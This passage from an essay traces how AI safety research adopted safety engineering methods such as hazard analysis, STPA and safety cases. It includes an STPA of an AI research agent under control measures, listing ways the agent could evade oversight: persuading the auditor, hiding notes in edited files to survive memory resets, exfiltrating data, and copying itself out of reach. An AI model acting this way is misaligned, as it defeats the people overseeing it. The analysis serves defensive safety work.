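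A *Technical AI Safety Reading List* adapted from that syllabus opens with a week on what artificial general intelligence is and how people might achieve it. The required readings include Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods that exploit more computing power tend to outperform others in AI. One optional reading is an essay by Yudkowsky. Fault trees, a safety engineering method, would be out of place in the first week of a course about future AI, but that week shows where newcomers began.

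*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* summarises a survey from early 2021 in which people interested in AI safety said what would help them. The 31 academics were much keener than the 89 people from industry on reading lists, overviews and ideas for problems to work on.

### Whom researchers thought the field was missing

Recruiters also asked established researchers what kinds of people the field lacked. For the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, Justen, Base and Li sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and 19 replied. They asked the experts whether the field should do more or less to reach various groups of people. Information security experts ranked highest, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising PhD students in machine learning.

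In their commentary, Justen and colleagues also mention policymakers, policy students and philosophers, but not safety engineers. Either the survey did not offer safety engineers as an answer or they ranked too low to discuss. The sample was small, and Justen and colleagues warned that it represents experts well known to experienced staff at their employer, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The survey is therefore a reasonable guide to what influential people in the field wanted, though a poor one to the field as a whole.

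These respondents ranked information security first, so they were happy to bring in specialists from an established profession that protects things. This rules out the simple explanation that they didn't want such outsiders. But the profession they chose is the one that deals with intelligent opponents, such as an AI that evades its restrictions or spies who want to steal one.

Some respondents, when asked what was going badly, mentioned the lack of any framework for assessing alignment plans. Engineers write safety cases for much the same purpose. A safety engineer in the group could at least have pointed out that such frameworks existed, even if a safety case might not have worked for a plan to align a machine that nobody had built.

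Around 125 alignment researchers, most of them under 30, answered an online survey in 2024. Some used the free-response questions to name disciplines the field needed more of. They listed cognitive psychology, neuroscience, game theory, behavioural science, law, sociology and philosophy, but not safety engineering.

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, asking open-ended questions, including one about the community's biggest mistakes. Nine thought the community had relied too much on abstract arguments such as Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's, and eight thought it was too insular. Two of the eight wanted better relations with AI ethics, whose researchers study present harms such as discrimination, and two wanted more contact with universities. Two others said that the field's computer scientists and mathematicians undervalued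 other disciplines. One of them, Gillian Hadfield, argued that many researchers misunderstood human norms because they did not consult social scientists.

None of the complaints McLean reports is about safety engineers. Interviewees did not choose from a list of answers, so this omission is harder to explain away than the one in the talent survey. However, people asked to name a missing discipline will usually name one they have heard of. The answers suggest that safety engineering did not occur to the respondents, but they are weak evidence of what the respondents would have thought of it.

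Some interviewees were nevertheless thinking about the same problems as safety engineers. Ben Cottier wanted research on off-switches because engineers design data centres to keep running through power cuts and similar trouble, which makes it hard to shut an AI down quickly. Reliability conflicts with safety here, as it does with the stronger pressure tank.

### How a reading list reproduces itself

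In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton study how the field produces and spreads its ideas. They treat it as an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and examine four of its activities: community-building through forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions.

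They illustrate the usual path with an imaginary computer science student interested in ethics. The student joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. In the evenings, the student reads papers on the forums about making those models safer. The people along this path have no reason to mention accident research, though they don't keep the student away from it.

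Ahmed said on the philosophy podcast *Overthink* (*Episode 101*) that most of the members had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. Their shared books included *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's books on effective altruism. Ahmed is a critic of the field and considers much of the alarm about AI hype, but the list of books fits what the guides recommended.

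Ahmed also reported a complaint from critical computer scientists that much of AI safety is too abstract. They argued that engineers could apply the systems engineering that keeps planes safe to some AI systems, if they studied each system where people use it. Their point is strongest for products already in use and weaker for machines that do not exist yet, because nobody can describe in detail the setting in which those will be used.

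Researchers already in the field could train, find funding and publish without leaving it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives several examples. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, said it was much easier to take someone already known than to vet a stranger from the internet. The AI professor David Krueger wrote in 2023 about why researchers outside universities did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. One reason they gave was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

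Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, also complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, kept reinventing their methods. This suggests that safety engineering was not the only field AI safety researchers overlooked. If they could miss methods from a neighbouring branch of their own subject, they were even more likely to miss a book about chemical plants. It is hard to accuse Transformer of hostility to the field, since its main funder is also one of the field's largest funders.

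The guides show how this process reinforced itself. 80,000 Hours thanks three researchers, including Adam Gleave and Jacob Hilton, for reviewing its later guide, which recommends Gleave's advice on getting a PhD and Hilton's course on deep learning. It also thanks Charlie Rogers-Smith, whose own career guide it draws on. These people were reasonable choices because they knew the work well. But people who had entered through machine learning were recommending what had been useful to them, so a gap in the reading list could last for years without anyone deciding to leave it there.

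### The case for hiring machine learning researchers

The field's defence is that it was short of people who could do machine learning. In its earlier review, 80,000 Hours wrote that funding was plentiful and that the main need was for people who could use it to do research. It estimated that only about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI in 2022. Many of their projects required someone to train a neural network, work out why training had failed, and try again. An expert in hazard analysis could have pointed out that a model might deceive its overseers, but could not have built an experiment to test whether it did.

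This argument became stronger as the models improved. Evan Hubinger, who defended MIRI's older theoretical work in an interview with McLean, said that three or four years earlier there had been no highly capable general models to experiment on. Now that there were, he thought the best work was all empirical. A small team with one opening in 2022 would have had good reason to hire a programmer rather than an accident investigator.

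But the guides also show that people could acquire these skills quickly. Daniel Ziegler left a doctorate in machine learning, prepared for six weeks and got a job at OpenAI. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, had no degree. 80,000 Hours reported that exceptionally talented people had moved in from other quantitative fields in less than a year. Many safety engineers know enough mathematics to make such a move.

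The shortage therefore explains why a safety engineer would have had to retrain, but not why the guides gave safety engineers so little reason to try. The guides described the existing knowledge of neuroscientists and social scientists as potentially useful, and the experts in the 2023 survey wanted information security specialists for their expertise. Adding a book on hazard analysis to a syllabus that already included automata theory would not have required anyone to give up a machine learning post.

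### Where the two groups met

Some researchers tried to bring AI and safety engineering together. From 2018, WAISE, a workshop on "artificial intelligence safety engineering", met alongside SAFECOMP, a long-running conference on computer safety. From 2019, a similar workshop called SafeAI met at AAAI, one of the large AI conferences. Leike recommends AAAI but not SAFECOMP in his syllabus, so a student who followed it might have come across SafeAI but probably not WAISE.

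The clearest example of a safety engineer inside an AI company is Heidy Khlaaf. She led safety audits of systems ranging from drones to large nuclear power plants, according to *Heidy Khlaaf*, a profile by her current employer, the AI Now Institute. She then led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code. AI companies do not usually publish what their employees trained in, so there may have been other safety engineers at these companies.

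In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), Khlaaf and four OpenAI colleagues, including Mishkin, began by testing what Codex could do. Traditional analysts can often skip this step because the designer of a pump, for example, knows roughly what it can do, but nobody knew this about Codex. Codex coped with two or three variables that depended on one another but struggled with four or more. It never correctly solved problems in which parts of a program running at the same time had to coordinate.

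The analysis itself uses four losses: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discriminatory harm, and errors of judgement with serious consequences. Khlaaf and colleagues looked for hazards from six kinds of source, including the model's applications, the design of the product around it, and the law. Alignment is just one of the six. They then gave each hazard a severity from 1 to 4 and a probability from A to E, and looked up the combination:

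| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review |
| 2: critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review |
| 3: major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review |
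| 4: minor | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means the company must stop operations and fix the problem at once. "Undesirable" means senior managers have to decide whether to accept the risk.

One hazard was that a programmer might give Codex code containing a mistake and get back code with further mistakes, which could expose users' data. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this 2B, which is unacceptable. They proposed security-checking tools, further training and better documentation, which they estimated would reduce the rating to 2C. Senior managers would then have to decide whether that was good enough. The analysis also covers people's behaviour, such as what they called "falling asleep at the wheel", when programmers trust the model so much that they stop checking its work.

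Khlaaf and colleagues carried out a version of an engineering procedure and published a sample of the results, which goes well beyond borrowing a word or citing a book. They adapted the procedure by writing new severity categories, because the standard ones did not cover manipulation or discrimination. They had too little data for numerical probabilities, so they relied on judgement informed by the tests. The AI Now Institute calls the framework "a de facto methodology used across AI labs", but its profile offers no evidence for this.

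Another hazard in the published sample was that people might use Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems. Khlaaf and colleagues rated it 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could not yet write anything so complicated. They proposed limiting how much users could request and how complex the code could be, and estimated that this would change the rating to 3E, which lowers the severity and leaves the probability the same. This is strange, because such limits might make it less likely that somebody builds a weapon but would not make the weapon less deadly. The change also doesn't affect the decision, since both ratings are acceptable after review.

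## System safety enters the reading lists, 2021–2023

While Khlaaf's team was analysing Codex at OpenAI, a few AI safety researchers began to cite safety engineers. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley who went on to run the Center for AI Safety, did much to introduce newcomers to the engineers' books.

### Hendrycks and the engineers' books

In 2021 Hendrycks and Carlini published a research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, with John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both co-written *Concrete Problems*. The paper describes much of its agenda in terms of hazards. Its four parts are robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment and systemic safety. The course *Intro to ML Safety* later taught the same division. One reason the paper gives for starting safety work early comes from a 1984 report on aircraft by Frola and Miller, who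 estimated that people make about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development.

Hendrycks and colleagues also cite research on high reliability organisations, such as those that run nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control with few catastrophes. They thought that similar organisations might one day operate AI systems, and asked what machine learning researchers could build for them. One answer was a detector that warns operators of anything unusual without raising so many false alarms that operators start to ignore them.

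Hendrycks and colleagues expected existing software safety methods to fall short on machine learning, just as methods for electromechanical hardware had fallen short on software. Nobody writes a neural network's weights, and no short patch will remove its errors. This is a good reason to expect trouble, but the history is at least as good an argument for adapting system safety as for replacing it. When hardware methods fell short on software, Leveson developed STPA, which kept the engineers' concepts of losses and hazards but dropped the assumption that an accident begins with a broken part.

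A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) went further in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, complaining that writers on existential risk from AI tended to rely on "inchoate hazard analysis" and offering them a vocabulary from system safety. Their references include at least six works on system safety and accidents, among them Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*. The reference lists of 2012 and 2016 had none, and MIRI's 2014 list had one that barely qualified.

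Hendrycks and Mazeika break risk down with a formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika multiply hazard, exposure and vulnerability to describe risk, though the multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. The owners of a chemical plant can reduce hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from a town, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. In AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika expect alignment research to reduce hazard, monitoring to reduce exposure, and robustness to reduce vulnerability. They then divide the product by people's ability to cope with an accident. If people lose control of a powerful AI, that ability may be zero, in which case the risk has no upper limit.

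Hendrycks and Mazeika define a hazard as "a source of danger with the potential to harm" and cite Leveson's book for this, but Leveson uses the word more narrowly, for a state of the system that designers can forbid. The looser definition allows them to put very different things on one list of "speculative hazards and failure modes". In Leveson's vocabulary, deception by an AI would be a cause of accidents, while a world stuck forever with one group's values is closer to a loss.

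They also measure reliability in "nines". If p is the probability of success, the number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. If catastrophes strike at random and at a constant rate, each extra nine makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.1%, for example, raises the expected wait from 100 years to 1,000. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody can measure p for a catastrophe that has never happened. Calling it "reliability" also invites readers to assume that a system that meets its specification is safe.

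Hendrycks and Mazeika offer researchers the X-Risk Sheet, a 15-item questionnaire to fill in about their own papers. Researchers state which hazards their work reduces, directly or indirectly, and whether it might also make AI more capable in general. The second question has no obvious counterpart in system safety. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at spotting anomalies, so a researcher can raise a safety score just by building a more capable model. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five papers. The sheet suits their intended readers, people who choose research projects, but it examines a paper rather than a system, so an AI company could not use it the way Thomas used his table for the train doors.

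Four of the ideas that Hendrycks and his co-authors borrowed reach different levels:

| Idea | What they did with it | Level of borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Layered defences | Defined "defense in depth" and said that their four research areas together could provide it | Word: the definition has no citation of its own |
| Tail events (rare but extreme) | Proposed tests on odd cases, such as a stop sign printed on a shirt | Citation, chiefly of Nassim Taleb, who writes on probability and finance |
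| Safety culture | Quoted a talk in which Leveson called it the most important thing to fix | Citation |
| Systemic factors, such as pressure to produce | Listed them and adapted Leveson's diagram of who controls whom | Citation, plus the first product of a method |

The last row comes closest to borrowing a method, but Hendrycks and Mazeika use their diagram only to show that many factors affect safety. They do not examine the commands in it as an analyst using STPA would.

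The sociologist Charles Perrow reached these readers alongside Leveson. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies will have accidents whatever their operators do, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and trouble spreads too fast to stop. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, cites Perrow, Leveson and official reports on Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) devotes a chapter to safety engineering, with a reading list of Leveson, Perrow, two books by Taleb and Anthropic's policy on scaling up its models, none of which were on Leike's 2016 syllabus.

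### What alignment readers made of Leveson

At least one alignment researcher had read Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* before Hendrycks cited it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who later helped write the Codex hazard analysis, recommended the book to the editor of a weekly alignment newsletter. In August 2020 the editor published a long, appreciative summary but doubted that the approach would help much with technical alignment. Leveson's theory deals with systems with levels, such as workers, teams and companies, in which each level constrains the one below. Alignment researchers were usually thinking about a single neural network or an idealised agent. A network has levels of a sort, since some parts detect edges and others dogs' faces, but nobody knew how to describe or control the intermediate levels of an advanced AI. The editor thought the book better suited to AI governance, where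 a constraint might require AI systems to report potentially important inventions to a committee.

A later reader was more dismissive and felt that most of the book's concepts did not apply to alignment. This reader had found the book through the Center for AI Safety's introductory course, which dates the comment to 2022 or later. The reader objected that humans would probably play no part in an AGI's optimisation process, and doubted that the constraints Leveson's method imposes could hold an AGI. The reader made exceptions for STPA, which might help in designing safety interlocks, and for the last chapter, on management and safety culture.

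Both objections are strongest when STPA is applied to the AI's own reasoning. But people also decide whether to release a model, what access to give it and when to shut it down, and STPA can treat each of these decisions as a command that somebody might give wrongly or too late. If the AI could defeat every constraint, the analysis would not protect anyone, though it would still list the constraints the developers were relying on.

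Another LessWrong reader had already urged people to try applying Leveson's methods to AI risk. Commenting on a 2021 post about how factories became safe, the reader called the methods revolutionary for industrial safety, reported never having seen anybody use them this way, and asked for links to any attempt. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* made one such attempt in 2025. In 2026, someone who appears to be the same reader linked to the old comment beneath an essay that applies Leveson to the loss of control over AI, and wrote of "hoping someone would take this and run with it for years".

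The essay's author had modelled such risks at the British government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. The essay treats developers, regulators and society at large as controllers, each of which has to sense what is happening, understand it, decide and act. An AI that copies itself to an outside computer escapes both the developer's logs and the developer's power to switch it off. The essay also uses the method to analyse the worry that constraints won't hold, which the sceptical reader had seen as a reason to put the method aside. An AI can act on its controllers, for instance by tampering with logs or influencing politicians, and each success makes the next one easier.

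Few people knew enough about both high-reliability engineering and AGI safety to settle whether the first had lessons for the second. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a 2026 post, was written by someone who had worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles. The writer disclaimed real expertise in that work but thought it plausible that hardly anyone understood both fields better.

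### Dobbe's lessons for AI

Dobbe drew on the same book in 2022, but wrote his chapter for people who govern and manage AI systems. He turned seven of Leveson's lessons into advice. Some, such as the difference between reliability and safety, need no new explanation for AI. Two others show what the engineers' approach adds.

The third lesson is that probability may not be the best way to understand risk. Developers usually train a model to make errors less likely on average, which combines many dangerous situations into one number without describing any of them. Dobbe recommends describing the whole process that the AI helps to control, and checking that the controller has a goal that includes safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves.

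Dobbe applies this to a Dutch scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk scores. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The system could act, because its scores informed officials' decisions, but it observed the wrong things, including ethnicity. It had no model of how a false accusation affects a family, and its goal included no safeguard against false accusations. An analyst who had included the families in the process would have asked what happens when the score is wrong, and might have required a proper means of appeal. Dobbe thinks this would have happened "naturally", but that is a judgment made in hindsight, and officials who saw the families mainly as suspects could have left them out of the diagram too.

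The sixth lesson is that systems drift towards higher risk. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, found that defences tend to decay when people are under pressure to save money. An organisation can therefore carry out a good hazard analysis and still have an accident years later, after staff have skipped checks and found shortcuts. To notice the drift, Dobbe recommends audits, investigations of accidents and near misses, and systems through which staff can report problems. Each can fail, because people behave differently when they expect an audit, investigators stop at the first convenient cause, and staff keep quiet if they expect punishment or think nobody will follow up. The managers at Uber had this kind of feedback in the recordings of their test drivers, but they let it lapse and rarely watched them.

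Dobbe warns that expecting these strategies to transfer easily would be naive, because AI systems are so flexible that their processes are hard to model. The chapter carefully explains and fully cites the concepts it borrows, but does not carry out an STPA on any system. Dobbe returned to the argument in a 2025 response to the International AI Safety Report.

### Thirty practitioners consider FMEA and STPA

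In the summer of 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues from Google, McGill University and the US Naval Postgraduate School interviewed 30 people at six companies about the methods for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). The interviewees were eleven researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers, all of whose work included assessing the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The team came from outside the alignment community and was interested in harms such as discrimination rather than extinction.

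Most interviews lasted an hour. The interviewer first asked how people handled risk in their current jobs, then spent about five minutes introducing each method and about ten minutes discussing it with them. The example was a car tyre for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. The interviewer alternated which method came first, and asked people to imagine applying both to a system they had already assessed.

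The version of FMEA they discussed scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, then multiplies the scores to set priorities. In standard practice, a failure that is hard to detect gets a high detection score. A failure scored 9, 2 and 10 has a product of 180 and takes priority over one scored 5, 5 and 2, which has a product of 50. Rismani and colleagues print the detection scale in reverse, which would make an easily detected failure look more dangerous.

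The interviewees strongly agreed that FMEA and STPA would bring useful structure to work that was often improvised. They could name failures, such as a chatbot that gives worse answers to people from poorer postcodes, but doubted that they could list them all. FMEA also requires a list of the system's functions, and a large model's functions have no clear boundaries inside the network. Interviewees liked that STPA starts with the people who might suffer a loss, but some feared that arrows between boxes would misrepresent social relationships. Several wondered how either method could work for a language model with no defined use.

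Their greatest doubts were about their employers. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products, and a risk assessment could delay a launch. One product manager said a company would need to "hire an entirely new type of person". STPA seemed especially demanding because it requires several teams to cooperate, and people wanted evidence that it worked before they tried it.

These are first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, mostly at large companies, after a brief introduction. They are weak evidence of how well FMEA or STPA would find hazards in a real AI system, but better evidence of the obstacles to using them, and a smaller study found similar obstacles. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) approached 37 people who worked on complex systems or taught the subject,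 and interviewed the eight who agreed. According to the paper, formal hazard analysis was mainly used in regulated industries, and some organisations discouraged it because a company that has written down a hazard may be liable for it. One interviewee had tried a new method at a company that liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the schedule.

So unfamiliarity with the literature was only part of the problem. Even people who were employed to prevent harm, and who liked the methods once they heard of them, did not expect their companies to adopt the methods easily. Rismani's group later applied safety engineering frameworks to the development of image generators in a 2023 paper, which *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites.

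### Khlaaf on borrowed words

By March 2023 Khlaaf was working at Trail of Bits, a software security company, and had become critical of how AI researchers used her profession's terms. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) first objects to treating alignment as safety. To an engineer, a requirement describes what a system must do to satisfy the people it serves, while safety means that the system does not harm people or its surroundings. Matching human values is therefore a requirement, and a developer whose AI meets it still has to ask what harm the system might cause. Khlaaf thinks the confusion has allowed AI developers to "abdicate safety".

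Alignment and safety are hard to separate. Leveson traces nearly all serious software accidents over two decades to flawed requirements, so people who try to get an AI's requirements right are working on a major cause of accidents. Many alignment researchers would also say that an AI that harms people is not aligned with their values. Khlaaf argues, however, that even a well-meant specification needs a separate risk assessment, because a complex system can meet the specification and still do damage nobody considered.

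Khlaaf considers FMEA unsuitable for AI. Engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas software fails because of its design and will fail again whenever the same conditions return. She disagrees here with Rismani and colleagues, although their interviewees' trouble in listing a model's functions supports her. AI developers also use "red teaming" differently from computer security specialists, for whom a red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI, the term means prompting a model until it produces something harmful, which Khlaaf would call boundary or stress testing. A customer who hears that a red team has examined a model may assume that the company has passed a much harder test.

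Khlaaf criticizes her own Codex framework for not explaining how to apply it across many uses, and for listing sources of hazards too general to guide a systematic search. To fix this, she borrows a concept from self-driving cars called the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as motorways in clear weather. She proposes that AI developers specify the application, the users, the ways into the system, the groups of people it might affect and the assets at stake. They would then assess the risks of each use separately, much as aviation authorities certify each aircraft design.

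Khlaaf's approach gives Rismani's interviewees a way to assess language models with no defined use, which is to define a use and assess the model for that. It works well for a hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes. It is less convincing for an agent that can write software and use the internet, because such an agent might leave its declared domain, which is what many alignment researchers fear most. Khlaaf also concedes that many of the engineers' methods do not transfer to machine learning. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn, so careful design cannot give the assurance that it gives for ordinary software. Hendrycks and colleagues had said much the same in 2021.

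In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues proposed an approach to AI safety "inspired by a system safety approach". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) uses the term "Engineering Conception" for the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, and objects that this view would exclude some other projects that aim to prevent harm from AI.

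## Safety engineers and AI researchers begin to work on the same problems, 2023–2026

By early 2023, AI safety researchers had begun to cite safety engineers, but few besides Khlaaf's team had carried out an engineering procedure on an advanced AI system. Over the next three years, researchers began to use the engineers' methods as well. Safety cases were adopted first and most widely. STPA came later, and only a few people have tried it on advanced AI, most of them outside the companies that build it.

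### Safety cases without hazard analysis

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which consist largely of if-then rules. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the company will take certain precautions. These rules set out when a company will act, but somebody still has to judge whether the precautions are good enough. Engineers in other industries use safety cases for that.

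In 2024 several groups, including researchers at the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), proposed that AI developers write safety cases too. Sketches soon followed. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model is too poor at hacking to add much danger, and cites its test results as evidence. This argument no longer holds once models improve. In a control argument, the developer assumes that an AI agent may be trying to deceive the company, and argues that the safeguards around it would still prevent serious harm. Google DeepMind added safety cases to its rules in 2025. If a model has reached one of the company's danger thresholds, a governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release.

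Hazard analysis usually supplies the evidence for a safety case. While writing *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius looked for it in the AI companies' frameworks and found expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic procedure. A company in this position can argue carefully about every risk on its list with little reason to think the list is complete.

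### What two assurance engineers found missing

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and both had written about AI software in 1988. MIRI briefly cited Rushby in 2014. In 2024, AISI held a conference on safety frameworks in Berkeley, and the two engineers offered their view as self-described outsiders. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they feared that AI developers would address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks they did address, or fail to explain their claims to the public.

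They set out how engineers make something like an autopilot safe, in eight steps:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather and the pilots.
2. State what the system must do, such as hold a given altitude.
3. Carry out a hazard analysis, which might identify an uncommanded dive.
4. Write safety requirements, for example that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard, including any that the remedies create.
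6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it, and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Write the safety case.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification (step 7), although the industry relies mostly on code reviews and testing and uses very little formal proof. They trace the accidents to step 5 and the steps that feed into it. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not accounted for a false reading from a single sensor. If the same pattern holds for AI, the early safety researchers who read about verification were reading about the part of the process where they were least needed. It may not hold, because aircraft software is much easier to verify than a neural network.

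Bloomfield and Rushby found hardly any of the process in the corporate and national frameworks they examined. Developers tested a model by trying to provoke bad behaviour and then adjusted the same model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. They made a partial exception for a British government research programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) promises safety measures like those people expect of critical infrastructure, built around a "gatekeeper", an AI meant to understand the real-world consequences of another AI's actions. Bloomfield and Rushby judged that this approach covered steps 1, 4 and 7 but lacked an explicit hazard analysis, a check on the requirements and an overall safety case, which they consider the hardest steps and the most likely to go wrong.

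They accept that the process fits general-purpose AI badly. Engineers can't describe the environment of a model that customers will use for all kinds of tasks, and nobody understands a trained network well enough to verify it. To deal with the range of uses, they suggest choosing some representative ones and taking each through the process. To deal with the lack of verification, they suggest guards, which are simple monitors like the one in the simplex architecture that Klein had described to MIRI. A nuclear reactor's protection system, for example, needs only a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and no detailed picture of the core. Guards work best where checking a result is easier than producing it, which is true of a reactor's temperature but less clearly true of ten thousand lines of code written by an agent that may have hidden something in it.

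The two engineers also thought AI researchers underestimated how much evidence a critical system needs. Aviation engineers may have to show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion hours. In Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, they state that testing alone is insufficient, and a short calculation shows why. If failures occur at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is

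e^(−rn)

If a model fails at a rate of r per hour, the chance of n hours without a failure falls to 5% when rn is about 3. To be 95% confident that r is below one in a billion, testers need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A company running a million copies of a model at once could log that many hours in about four months. But it would have to release the model to run this test, and the hours would count only if people kept using the model in the same way.

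A safety case can also mislead the people who write it, as the Nimrod case did. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to record every doubt as a claim, which somebody must then refute or openly accept as a remaining risk. They complain that AI researchers use safety cases with too little scepticism, but they give no example. Only three of their 43 references are by AI researchers, and none of those is a safety case for an AI system. Like AI researchers, the engineers had apparently read little of the other field's literature.

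### STPA on an AI research agent

Mylius ran an STPA on the imaginary system from one of the published sketches, the safety case for control. In this system, an AI company lets a language-model agent run experiments on its secret code. The agent can change files and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. A weaker but trusted model and a second copy of the agent check its work. Software resets the agent's memory between tasks and sends suspicious work to a human auditor. A group of developers called the blue team can shut everything down.

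Mylius drew the boundary of the system around the whole company, so that its staff were part of what he analysed. He listed six losses and followed one of them, the theft of intellectual property. The hazard was that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. He then drew the control structure and asked of each command the four questions that Thomas had asked about the train doors. From the resulting table he chose four entries, to show a range rather than the worst, and looked for causes:

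| What goes wrong | A possible cause |
|---|---|
| The blue team delays the shutdown after an attempted theft | Managers want an urgent project finished, and security staff lack the authority to overrule them |
| The memory reset does not work | The software has a bug, and nothing checks that the memory is empty |
| The auditor passes malicious code as trustworthy | The agent has persuaded the auditor, who reads its messages and reviews its work repeatedly |
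| The agent carries information from one task to the next | It hides notes to itself in small changes to files it is allowed to edit |

The first row is the easiest to act on. MIRI's mathematicians had studied whether an AI would let people press the off-switch. In this scenario the switch works, but the staff persuade themselves that closer monitoring is enough and don't press it. An analyst who considered only the model and its monitors would probably have missed this problem. A fairly easy remedy is to let the security staff stop the agent without asking the research managers.

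Mylius reports that STPA brought out factors missing from the original safety case, but that safety case was a sketch and was not meant to be exhaustive. He also started from an existing list of 18 hazards, so STPA did not have to find those. He does not claim that only STPA could have found the causes in the table. The fertiliser-plant comparison was a better test because it concerned a real plant where something had gone wrong. Mylius worked from a published description of an invented deployment, and he recommends that a company try the method on a real one.

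He expects that one or two people could run such a trial, and that somebody who already works in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks. His main evidence is a pilot at Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of an online service. Google would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known earlier about the defects they found. Thomas co-wrote the account of that pilot, so this evidence too comes partly from people who developed the method.

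The paper clearly borrows a method, and its reference list looks very different from those of the early papers. About 20 of its 45 references deal with system safety, accidents or safety cases.

### Machines that look for the gap

MIRI objected in 2014 that a machine with goals might behave well only because someone was inspecting it, and that engineers' categories would not cover this. The last two rows of the table suggest that the categories can. When an analyst asks why a controller has wrong information, the cause might be a broken sensor on a train, or an agent that persuaded the auditor in the AI company.

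But Mylius had to think of the answer, persuasion, himself, and an agent cleverer than the analyst might think of something else. If an analyst overlooks a way for train doors to fail, it may be years before that failure happens by chance, whereas an agent trying to get out can search for what the analyst missed. A finished table is therefore weaker evidence that an agent is safe than that a door is, though drawing it up is just as useful.

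In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) listed ways AI could make each part of a simple control loop fail, to help other analysts think of possible failures. STAMP is Leveson's theory of accidents, on which STPA is based. They tested the list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The loop has a single controller, so the work does not yet cover groups of agents or AI that modifies itself. Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether the framework can apply to AGI, and say that there can be no evidence yet.

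Both projects came out of AI governance programmes, not AI companies. Mylius wrote his paper on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Barrett's team worked through a taskforce at Arcadia Impact, with advice from Mylius. A preprint of June 2026 applied an older method, fault trees, to the loss of control over advanced AI, with experts supplying the probabilities. John Ridgway had complained to MIRI about the same practice in road traffic engineering, where the probabilities concerned existing equipment.

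### Why the sceptics remain unconvinced

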